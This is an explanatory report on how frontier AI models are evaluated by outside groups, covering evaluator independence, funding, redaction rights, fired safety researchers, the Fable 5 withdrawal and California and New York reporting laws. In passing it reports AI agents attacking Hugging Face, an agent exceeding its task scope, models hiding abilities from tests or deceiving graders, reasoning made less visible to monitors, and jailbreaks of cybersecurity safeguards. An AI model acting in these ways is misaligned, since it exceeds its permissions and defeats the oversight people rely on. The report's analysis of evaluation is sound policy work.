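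For-profit evaluators also have investors to satisfy. Vals AI, which tests how well models perform industry-specific tasks, raised $40 million in August and grew from eight employees to about 30 this year. LMArena, which ranks models by asking the public to compare their answers, raised $150 million in January. It makes its money by selling evaluation services to AI companies and other businesses, and OpenAI, Google and xAI use its results to improve their models (LMArena 2026). The business is workable, but some of its customers are companies whose products it ranks. Neither firm mainly tests for dangerous abilities, and it is not obvious who besides the developers would pay a commercial evaluator to do so.

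OpenAI has reportedly been interested in buying Goodfire, the interpretability company that is to help monitor OpenAI's training runs. A purchase would turn an outside evaluator into a department of OpenAI. Even the prospect of a sale creates a conflict of interest, because people who hope to sell have a reason not to upset the likely buyer.

### What counts as independent

On 18 September, the day Anthropic announced the Accenture partnership, more than 100 AI researchers, including AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The letter's minimum conditions, as quoted in The Straits Times, are that frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment or reward depend on its findings.

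Accenture appears to fail the condition on other business. METR meets all of the conditions, and so does Apollo if it follows its own rules. The conditions are a modest minimum, because a company could meet them and still choose its own evaluator, pay a flat fee, and replace the evaluator after an unwelcome report. Random assignment in Gujarat removed companies' power to choose and replace their evaluators.

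Critics including David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. That is a good answer about company money, but it does not address personal ties, some of which METR has disclosed. METR works from a research centre that also hosts AI company staff, and some people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company employees.

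*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR's spokesperson said that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. That is a fair defence of the August report, but METR has since agreed to examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, so it now needs to keep that investigator off the work or explain why it has not.

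Sacks has his own reasons to distrust testers, since he worried in June that overzealous testing would slow deployment. But people who want stronger oversight make similar criticisms. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic under the rules for financial auditors, who generally may not audit people they have lived with or dated. This may well be true. Such rules are practical in accountancy because another qualified accountant is usually available. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with enough expertise in AI will probably have crossed paths in their careers. Under its conflict policy, METR accordingly weighs "required skills and potential bias" and discloses the conflicts that remain.

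Desai (2026), who works in the auditing business, points out in *Schellman CEO* that the White House accord requires an independent assessment without defining who is qualified to do it, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. She gives the example of a firm that helps design a company's controls and later judges whether they work.

Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, and *Fortune* discloses this above her article. She proposes minimum qualifications, independent quality reviews and, where appropriate, accreditation, which would favour firms like hers over small non-profits. Her description of the accord is accurate, though, and anybody can check it against the one-page text. She also concedes that neither auditors nor technical evaluators are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system, which suggests the article is not purely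 a sales pitch.

### Whether there are enough evaluators

The field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI companies. Most are small. METR, the best known, has fewer than 50 full-time staff, six of whom work inside Anthropic. If METR placed a team of that size in each of the six companies that signed the accord, it would use 36 people and have few left for other work.

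Barnes earlier described fundraising as one of the limits on METR's hiring, because AI companies were offering such high pay. METR has since raised far more money, but Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that it still struggles to hire enough researchers. AI companies can offer people access as well as pay. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim (2026) describes economists and philosophers leaving universities for AI companies, and says an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times a typical professor's salary. He compares this to the revolving door between regulators and the industries they police. An evaluator who might later want a job at Anthropic has a reason to be agreeable, even if the evaluator's employer takes no money from the company.

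People also move from AI companies to evaluators, as an Anthropic employee recently did by joining METR. These hires bring knowledge that is hard to get elsewhere, but they can also have a financial interest in their former employer, because they may still hold shares that they cannot yet sell.

The supply of evaluators looks larger if it includes accountants, consultants and defence contractors such as Booz Allen, which already evaluates AI systems for clients. They can check whether a control exists and whether staff follow it, but far fewer people can tell whether a model hid its abilities during a test. Because the accord accepts an "auditor or evaluator", all six companies can probably hire somebody by 31 December without increasing the number of people who can detect hidden abilities. Anka Reuel of Stanford University suggested to NPR that academics, government agencies and civil society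 groups could also evaluate models. Anthropic is also looking beyond the usual organisations and is in talks with Hugging Face.

### Ways to change who chooses and who pays

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) is the most detailed proposal for a pooled fund. Each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimated at $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit, advised by industry and civil society, would run the fund, which would select and pay the assessors. They cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its books and overlooked signs of fraud before Enron collapsed.

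The sums are realistic, since Anthropic's expected spending on the Accenture partnership averages at least $200 million a year, four times the highest contribution in the proposal. The harder problem is that a fund cannot make a company give assessors adequate access. A developer could pay its share and then give the fund's assessor only four days with a restricted model. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI partly addresses this. It says that developers of models that could pose "systemic risks" need to give external evaluators free access for testing, according to Fortune (2026). This makes free computing less of a favour to evaluators, because every such developer has to offer it.

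Government money would also remove the commercial link, and METR already receives some. But the amounts in the United States are small. CAISI's annual appropriation is $10 million, a twentieth of what Anthropic expects to spend each year on the Accenture partnership. A government can also have views about the results. According to Curi, some White House officials think the existing evaluators are too close to the top AI companies. An administration that paid for evaluations could direct the work to organisations it prefers.

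The US government has chosen a private evaluator before. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* describes a 2025 agreement between the company, best known for preparing training data, and the federal institute that became CAISI. The two would develop tests jointly, Scale would run them, and developers could choose whether to share the results with the government. A few months later Meta bought 49% of Scale. Even a government that selects an evaluator carefully would therefore need the power to drop it if its ownership changes.

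Random assignment would deal most directly with a company's power to choose its evaluator. There are so few evaluators that it could work only within a specialty, for example by drawing lots among three or four groups that can test biological risks. Any group with a serious conflict of interest would be excluded first. Koivula and Tlaie suggest a milder version, in which assessors who work with one company rotate after a set period. Rotation limits how friendly the two sides become, but it also loses what the assessors have learned about the company. METR's team at Anthropic, for example, will need time to learn how the company works, and a replacement would have to start over.

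Disclosure is cheaper and could start immediately. Several evaluators have adopted AEF-1, the voluntary standard that SecureBio applies, which includes questions about conflicts of interest. Outsiders know about METR's shared offices and SecureBio's four days with Astra because of such disclosures. Disclosure lets readers treat a report with suitable caution, but it doesn't remove the conflict. Companies should also have to disclose conflicts because they may know about them, as Anthropic knew about its joint business with Accenture when it announced the evaluation.

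Accreditation would set a minimum standard of competence, which the accord lacks. Accountants have already started to combine their methods with technical tests. Desai cites a joint offering from the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, and AIUC, which certifies AI agents. It combines an established examination of a company's controls with quarterly retesting of its agents. But accreditation does little to change evaluators' incentives. Arthur Andersen and the auditors who filed false readings in Gujarat were all licensed.

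Back-checks have attracted less attention than funding, and evaluators could introduce them without waiting for a new fund or law. In a back-check, a second group, chosen and paid by someone other than the developer, would rescore a random sample of the first group's test runs. The second group could disagree with some judgements and still notice that a tester had ignored cheating or dropped inconvenient runs. Reading transcripts a second time can change a result substantially, as METR's reviewers showed with GPT-5.4.

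## Who decides what is published

Even an evaluator that takes no money from a company can't publish everything it learns there. Before it gets access to an unreleased model, it signs a non-disclosure agreement covering whatever the company shows it. After testing, it writes a draft report, and the company marks what it wants removed. Removing confidential material before publication is called *redaction*. Some contracts only let the company request redactions, while others also let it approve or reject the text. Ideally, the published report includes a note on whether the missing material mattered.

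### What METR agreed to

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's report on its test of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review would check for confidential information and not change METR's conclusions. METR says it changed no conclusions and did not soften its tone, and it was free to publish anything that relied only on public information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

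That right could have mattered because METR relied partly on scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model could not fully automate AI research. If those scores had suggested that it could, OpenAI could have stopped METR from saying so. The reassuring conclusion is therefore slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because readers can't be sure they would have seen an alarming one.

METR had better terms in its spring pilot, in which none of the four companies could veto the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made only minor edits in response. But each company could remove or anonymise its own non-public information, and could withdraw silently at any point before approving the use of any of that information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a company with worse results joined and then dropped out.

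METR also chose to hold back, partly to protect its working relationships with the companies. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment, and it contested relatively few redactions. It told readers that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. But METR decided what counted as important, and it admits that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

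Publication rights have not steadily improved. The pilot began in February, yet in June METR accepted weaker rights from OpenAI, one of the companies in the pilot. According to Reuters, METR and Redwood Research also changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their August report on the Hugging Face attack in response to OpenAI's feedback, and OpenAI redacted non-public information. The two groups stand by their findings and say that nothing else important to their conclusions was lost. They also admit that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents influenced how they wrote and redacted the report. Changes of emphasis matter in a 91-page report because many people will read only the summary.

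### The negotiations in October

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But in private, both companies still wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, according to two people who described the talks to Reuters. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

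Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before control their own methods, conclusions and what they publish. For new evaluators, it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides get to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

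These answers are more generous than the demands Reuters described, but they leave the companies a lot of control. Reuters saw a contract under which an evaluator may not publish confidential information without the company's consent. If the company also decides what is confidential, it can remove much of what an editor could. Anthropic's right of approval is understandable for a new evaluator that might reveal a secret by accident, but new evaluators also have the most to lose from a quarrel with their first big client.

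The companies worried that evaluators would carry secrets to their rivals. One proposal was to have company employees observe the evaluators as they work. Another was to stop an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, which would tie up scarce specialists and keep them from comparing companies.

### OpenAI's terms in November

OpenAI had set out its general position in September. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that developers would get time to fix problems before an evaluator published them, and could request redactions. This delay, like the usual one for security flaws, is reasonable if it has an end date. Without one, a company could keep a finding secret by taking a long time to fix the problem.

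Under its agreement with Apollo Research, OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. It can also ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two public reports, even when that information is the evidence for a conclusion. But under the terms that thezvi quotes, OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. UA.News reports a similar promise about the information that OpenAI gives Apollo.

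A rule against objecting to findings because they are embarrassing gives evaluators some protection, though a company can nearly always find another reason. Suppose Apollo discovers that a particular reward taught a model to deceive its graders. OpenAI could not object on the grounds of embarrassment, but it could claim that the reward was a trade secret. Apollo could then publish its conclusion and explain that the evidence had been left out.

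Apollo cannot publish anything based on a conversation with an employee unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it, a step the agreement calls *attestation*. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system had been off for a week, Apollo would have to find this in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions. The rule helps keep gossip and misunderstandings out of the published findings, which is a real risk when visitors spend only four months at a company. It also gives OpenAI advance notice of anything serious that its staff have said.

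Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI reads the report first and can request redactions. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. This restriction undermines a main reason for embedding evaluators, which is to catch dangers during internal use. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests miss deception in an internal model, the public may not learn of it until the model is released, if ever.

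| Evaluation | What the company can do before publication | What the evaluator can tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol | Review and approve the report; block conclusions about risk that depend on non-public information | That OpenAI had these rights |
| METR, four-company pilot | Remove or anonymise its own non-public information; withdraw silently | Whether redactions mattered to the conclusions, but not whether a company withdrew |
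| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Request redaction of confidential evidence; decline to confirm what staff said | How redactions and refusals limited the conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Read the report and request redactions; keep out all results about internal-only models | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether its restrictions affected the conclusions |

### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

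On 1 October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. AFP's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reports that this included work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models.

The three then published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, and the company's research leaders replied on 9 October. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the leaders said the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They also said the dismissals had nothing to do with the researchers raising safety concerns and that OpenAI does not dismiss anyone for doing so.

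Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* relays more background reported by The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI had begun a leak inquiry after a September article about the design of its Astra model. The security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. OpenAI suspected them of passing details of its model designs, partly in self-deleting messages, to Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

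The researchers deny breaking any rules. Korbak says OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. He had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. The letter says that Balesni, who was working with other companies to make sure AI models can still be monitored, took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

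Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not described the additional breach and some of the messages may no longer exist. Both sides could be partly right, since the same information can be useful to a safety researcher and valuable to a competitor. OpenAI is entitled to act against an employee who leaks the design of a model, and disappearing messages are a poor way to share company information even for a good purpose. Whatever the facts, employees who don't know exactly what the three did wrong will probably tell evaluators less than the rules allow.

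The terms OpenAI agreed to in November could make this worse. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and request official statements about things they learn informally. This process works for an engineer offering a technical explanation, but it works badly for someone who wants to report that a manager skipped a safety test, because the company learns of the approach before the evaluator hears the complaint.

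Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that staff help evaluators find their blind spots. The September open letter on evaluators' independence, which had more than 200 signatories by October, also calls for protection from retaliation. A written rule about what staff may tell evaluators would help OpenAI too, by making a real leak easier to distinguish from an honest conversation.

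### When a trade secret is also the evidence

The facts that AI companies most need to protect can be the same facts that show the risk, which gives the companies a good argument for controlling publication. For example, the article that set off OpenAI's leak inquiry reportedly described a design that improves Astra's performance but makes its reasoning less visible to people. Competitors would want to know how the design works so they could copy it, and evaluators would want to know because monitoring systems often rely on reading a model's reasoning.

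METR's autumn assessment at Anthropic had the same difficulty because it drew on training figures and forecasts that rivals would also like to see, and the company removed most of the best evidence from it. When safeguards are tested, the danger of publishing the results comes more from criminals than from competitors, since criminals could use a full description of a successful jailbreak to repeat it.

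Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, say there is a privacy problem if the evaluator needs information that the model's owner wants to keep from it. This information can include the model's architecture, training data and methods, and internal calculations.

Evaluators have secrets as well. Test questions that a developer sees may end up in its next model's training data, and that model could then score well without being more capable. A developer that knows the method in detail could also prepare for the test, as Volkswagen did when it programmed cars to detect official emissions tests and run differently during them. Let *P*<sub>E</sub> be what the evaluator wants to keep private and *R*<sub>M</sub> what the owner needs to know about the evaluator's work, such as whether it stays within the agreed limits. Bucknall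 and colleagues call it a *mutual privacy problem* when these sets also overlap. The proposal to have company employees observe embedded evaluators would create this overlap, because the observers might see the tests.

Developers can reply that cooperation improves a test. After an early audit by the group that became METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off, but they think a developer could provide much of the same help by giving evaluators more access and information.

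The companies' argument justifies withholding details much better than withholding conclusions. METR could report that it was very unsure how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research without publishing the figures behind that judgement. But the more evidence a company removes, the more readers have to rely on the evaluator's competence and independence. Occasionally even a conclusion reveals sensitive information, such as which kind of attack gets past a monitoring system. Delaying publication until the company has fixed the problem is then usually enough.

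### Rules for disclosure

Governments have begun to say what a good report should contain. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* gives guidance from a member of the international measurement network that has also advised third-party evaluators. It recommends that evaluators be open by default and, at a minimum, explain the test's purpose and method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the results and any conflicts of interest.

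The guidance also calls for confidence intervals. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87% may be no better.

The department's guidance gives three reasons to withhold information: the test material is dangerous, the results would help people get around safeguards, or publication would let future models train on the questions. All three protect the public or the test, and none covers trade secrets, so the guidance is little help to an evaluator whose client wants to remove a commercially sensitive figure. The department also refers evaluators to a reporting template from CAISI, which has published no assessments since June.

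METR wants clearer standards for what companies must disclose to evaluators and to the public. A useful rule would list what a company can never treat as confidential, which could include the evaluator's overall conclusion, how confident the evaluator is in it, which requests the company refused, and whether the company withdrew before the end. None of these would normally help a competitor build a model. Such a rule would have prevented the undisclosed withdrawals in METR's pilot, although some companies might then have declined to take part. The rule is probably worth losing some participants once outside evaluation is routine, but METR had reason to accept undisclosed withdrawals in a first attempt.

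### Statements of what is missing

OpenAI agreed to let Apollo explain the conditions and limits of its work, a right Apollo calls *meta-transparency*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this agreement as an essential part of the pilot. Apollo is already criticising the terms in public. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale fear that Apollo will be unable to reach a definitive result. Because of this openness, readers will know in advance to treat a reassuring report with caution.

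Readers of such a statement learn that evidence is missing, but not what it was. Someone other than the company and the evaluator needs to read the full version. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes about redactions there. The committee could notice if OpenAI had used confidentiality to hide a bad result. But it belongs to OpenAI's foundation, so the public would still be relying on people connected to the company.

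The Canadian guidance recommends sharing different levels of detail with the public, with trusted bodies such as governments, and with the developer. A government office or an independent reviewer could then read the evidence and say publicly whether it supports the conclusion, without revealing the evidence itself. This would be a stronger check than a note from the evaluator, as long as the company does not choose the reviewer.

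### Technical ways to protect both sides

Some secrets could stay hidden during the test itself, for example through a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A developer might use one to prove that a published score came from a particular model without showing anyone the model. However, the systems that Bucknall and colleagues reviewed protect only the developer and assume that the developer can see the whole audit.

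A *secure enclave*, a sealed area of a computer chip, can run a test while hiding the developer's and evaluator's data from each other. In an early demonstration, the enclave could run only benchmark tests, and the evaluator had to learn the model's architecture, one of the things Anthropic most wants to keep from METR. Bucknall and colleagues also suggest a neutral intermediary that sees everything and passes each side only what it needs. This requires no new technology, but both sides would have to trust the intermediary, and the developer would have to give up some control.

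These methods suit tests with fixed questions and a score. They are much less useful for an embedded evaluator, who reads records, follows up on surprises and talks to staff. Publication also still depends on the contract, so an evaluator can learn a fact safely but have no right to publish it.

As a simpler measure that could start now, Bucknall and colleagues propose giving each version of a model an arbitrary identification number that reveals nothing about the model's design. If the developer published the number with the model and the evaluator printed it in the report, readers could check whether the report covered the released version. They would still have to trust the developer to label its models honestly until cryptographic proofs can confirm the labels.

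## Who has to act when a test finds a danger

An outside evaluator that finds a danger can warn the company and, if its contract allows, the public. It can't stop a release, because American law does not require a developer to pass an outside test before releasing a model. The outcome therefore depends on who else hears about the danger and whether any rule requires them to respond.

| Who might act | Does a rule require it? | What happens if they do nothing |
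|---|---|---|
| Company safety team | Only the company's own safety framework, which two state laws partly back | The release goes ahead; the state may seek a penalty if the company broke its framework |
| Company board | The White House accord says so, but it is voluntary | No penalty under the accord |
| Customers and insurers | No | The company loses no business |
| Federal agencies | No, though some can use general powers over exports and consumer protection | The model stays available |
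| State authorities | They receive reports and can seek penalties, but need not stop a release | The model stays available |
| Courts | Only after somebody sues | Victims go uncompensated and the company need not change |

### Inside the company

The company's safety team usually learns of a danger first. It often acts without outside pressure, as OpenAI did when it fixed every problem that four private red-teaming groups had found in GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards. SecureBio found that the same model refused too few high-risk biology prompts, but it is unclear whether OpenAI tightened the safeguards in response.

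METR's warning about rogue deployments, from its spring pilot, is harder to judge. METR had no power to make the four companies change anything. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The public can't tell whether OpenAI had improved its monitoring after METR's private report and still missed the attack, or had done little.

State law now gives safety frameworks some force. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish the danger levels they test for and the precautions they will take, and bars them from lying about whether they comply, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. New York's RAISE Act will also require them to follow their frameworks, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. But each company still writes its own framework, and SB 53 lets it change the framework if it publishes the new version within 30 days.

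Outsiders can accuse a company of breaking its promises, but only the state attorney general can seek a penalty under California's SB 53. In February, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated the law with its model GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI disputed this, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026).

Companies sometimes hold models back. OpenAI delayed its newest model in late September over safety concerns, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). ITPro reports that an Astra agent had gone beyond the scope of its tasks. OpenAI seems to have discovered this itself, though, and there is no well-documented case of a developer cancelling a release because a private evaluator advised against it.

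If the safety team does nothing, the board can overrule it. The accord asks a board committee to make sure the company fixes what its reviewers find. The Hugging Face attack happened despite a binding 2025 agreement between OpenAI and California that calls for an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report.

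Scott Kupor, vice chair of the administration's Super Intelligence Force, suggested in October that auditors could report to boards while the government kept the power to check compliance and punish failures. MeriTalk describes this as an idea under discussion. The accord does not give the government that power.

### Customers and insurers

Customers can stop buying a model that fails a test, but few of them see the results if the company keeps the report private. Many also want fewer safeguards. Users of Anthropic's Fable 5 complained that its safeguards blocked too much, so a company that responds to a bad test result by blocking more requests may annoy its customers.

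An insurer could in theory charge a developer more after a bad result, or refuse to cover it. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that such an insurance market is hard to create because insurers have no trusted outside assessment of catastrophic risk. Freedman's organisation promotes independent verification and would welcome that market, but the point is reasonable, because an insurer can't set a sensible price from the developer's own system card.

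Customers who find a danger in a model can report it to the government as well as stop buying. In June 2026, Amazon, which uses Anthropic's models and sells access to them, found a weakness in one of them and reported it to the government.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with strict cybersecurity safeguards, while a small group of Glasswing partners got Mythos 5 with fewer. Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI, private groups and Anthropic's own staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None had found a universal jailbreak, but UK AISI had come closest. Within hours it got the model to answer single malicious questions,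 and after two more days it could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack.

Amazon's researchers found a narrower weakness when they got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). David Sacks said the White House then asked Dario Amodei to fix the model or withdraw it, and Amodei declined.

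On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. It says the department's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* says the letter reportedly relied on the Export Control Reform Act and rules about military-intelligence uses. The government never published the letter in the Federal Register, the official record of federal rules.

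Anthropic then repeated Amazon's experiment on eight other models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all of them could write the same exploit code, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic was defending its own product, but the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recounts that more than 100 cybersecurity leaders also argued in an open letter that Fable 5 was not uniquely dangerous.

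Anthropic nevertheless trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says it considered both extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 returned only for approved American organisations.

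This is the clearest documented case of a private finding changing both a model's safeguards and its availability. But the finding was informal, reached the cabinet by telephone, and outweighed thousands of hours of organised testing. CAISI's tests seem to have had little effect, although its director, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle for influence among Sacks, Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. Evaluation probably mattered more at the end, when CAISI could confirm that the new safeguards worked. Even then, Bessent and Wiles were pressing the Commerce Department to restore access.

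Anthropic has since proposed a way to judge such findings, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on four questions:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily others could find it

Amazon's technique would score low on the first question if weaker models can do the same thing. A common scale would have made the June argument between Anthropic and the White House more specific. However, Anthropic proposes to use the scores to guide its own response, and the proposal does not require a company to withdraw a model, whatever the score.

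### GPT-5.6 and "de facto" licensing

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 widely on 26 June. At the government's request, it instead began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

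OpenAI had shown the government the models' capabilities in advance, but neither side has published a test result that explains the delay or the approval. The universal jailbreaks that UK AISI found would have been a good reason for caution, but no public evidence connects them to the decision.

The technology policy specialist Adam Conner calls this arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The executive order of 2 June explicitly stated that it created no licensing requirement, yet ten days later the government forced two models off the market. OpenAI knew this when officials asked it to limit GPT-5.6. In Conner's view, a company that has just seen its rival punished is not really free to refuse.

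That argument is persuasive about the pressure on companies, but a proper licence would at least have conditions that a developer could read. In *The Many Open Questions*, published by the legal outlet Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) asks which models the unpublished framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to UK AISI, which depends on early access to American models.

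Conner accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily. He wants Congress to require disclosure and court review, and perhaps to give itself the power to overrule the decision. He warns that without such limits, an administration could give its own party early access or hold back a company that competes with its friends. He does not claim that this happened in June.

Under the Atlantic Council's proposal, the Commerce Department could restrict a model only after a written finding from CAISI, and an emergency order would require a written finding of broad, ongoing harm. Congress would receive that finding within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it. Based on what is publicly known, Amazon's report probably would not have met this standard.

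Companies might tell CAISI less if their disclosures could lead to a shutdown. The Atlantic Council therefore suggests that the thresholds for review should not depend on what companies volunteer. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) points out that export rules for encryption long used published thresholds, such as key length, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. AI abilities are harder to measure than key length, but with published thresholds a company could at least know in advance what would trigger a review.

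### Reporting laws in California and New York

California and New York are the two states with reporting laws written specifically for frontier models. California's SB 53 is already in force. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 and that it takes effect in 2027.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
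|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Who enforces the law | Attorney general | Attorney general, with some powers for the new office |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

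The penalties are small for a company the size of Anthropic, which expects to spend about 200 times California's maximum penalty each year on its partnership with Accenture. A developer might worry more about bad publicity than about the penalty.

A bad test result is usually not an incident under these laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists as incidents a catastrophic risk that materialises and a loss of control that causes death or injury. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* adds a model that deliberately evades its developer's safeguards. If SecureBio found that an unreleased model could help someone make a weapon, none of these events would have happened yet.

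Under a separate part of SB 53, a large developer that releases a model must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and any third-party involvement, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The developer must therefore describe any danger found in testing, but it can still release the model unless its own framework forbids it.

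Every three months, large developers also send the state a summary of their assessments of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These summaries are confidential, and the state's public-records law does not cover incident reports. Officials may pass an incident report to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. The state therefore has information that the public lacks, but SB 53 doesn't specify what officials have to do with it.

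The reports can be brief. In both states, a company gives the date, the reason the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use was involved, according to CounselStack and IRMI. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI wants mandatory reporting to come with the power to investigate serious incidents, according to the institute. Officials can learn from a company's short statement that something went wrong, but they need records and interviews to find out why.

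SB 53 also strengthens whistleblower protections for employees who report AI safety violations, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*. These protections could help an OpenAI engineer who learns that a manager ignored an evaluator's warning. They probably do not help the evaluator, who works for a different employer and is still bound by a non-disclosure agreement. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

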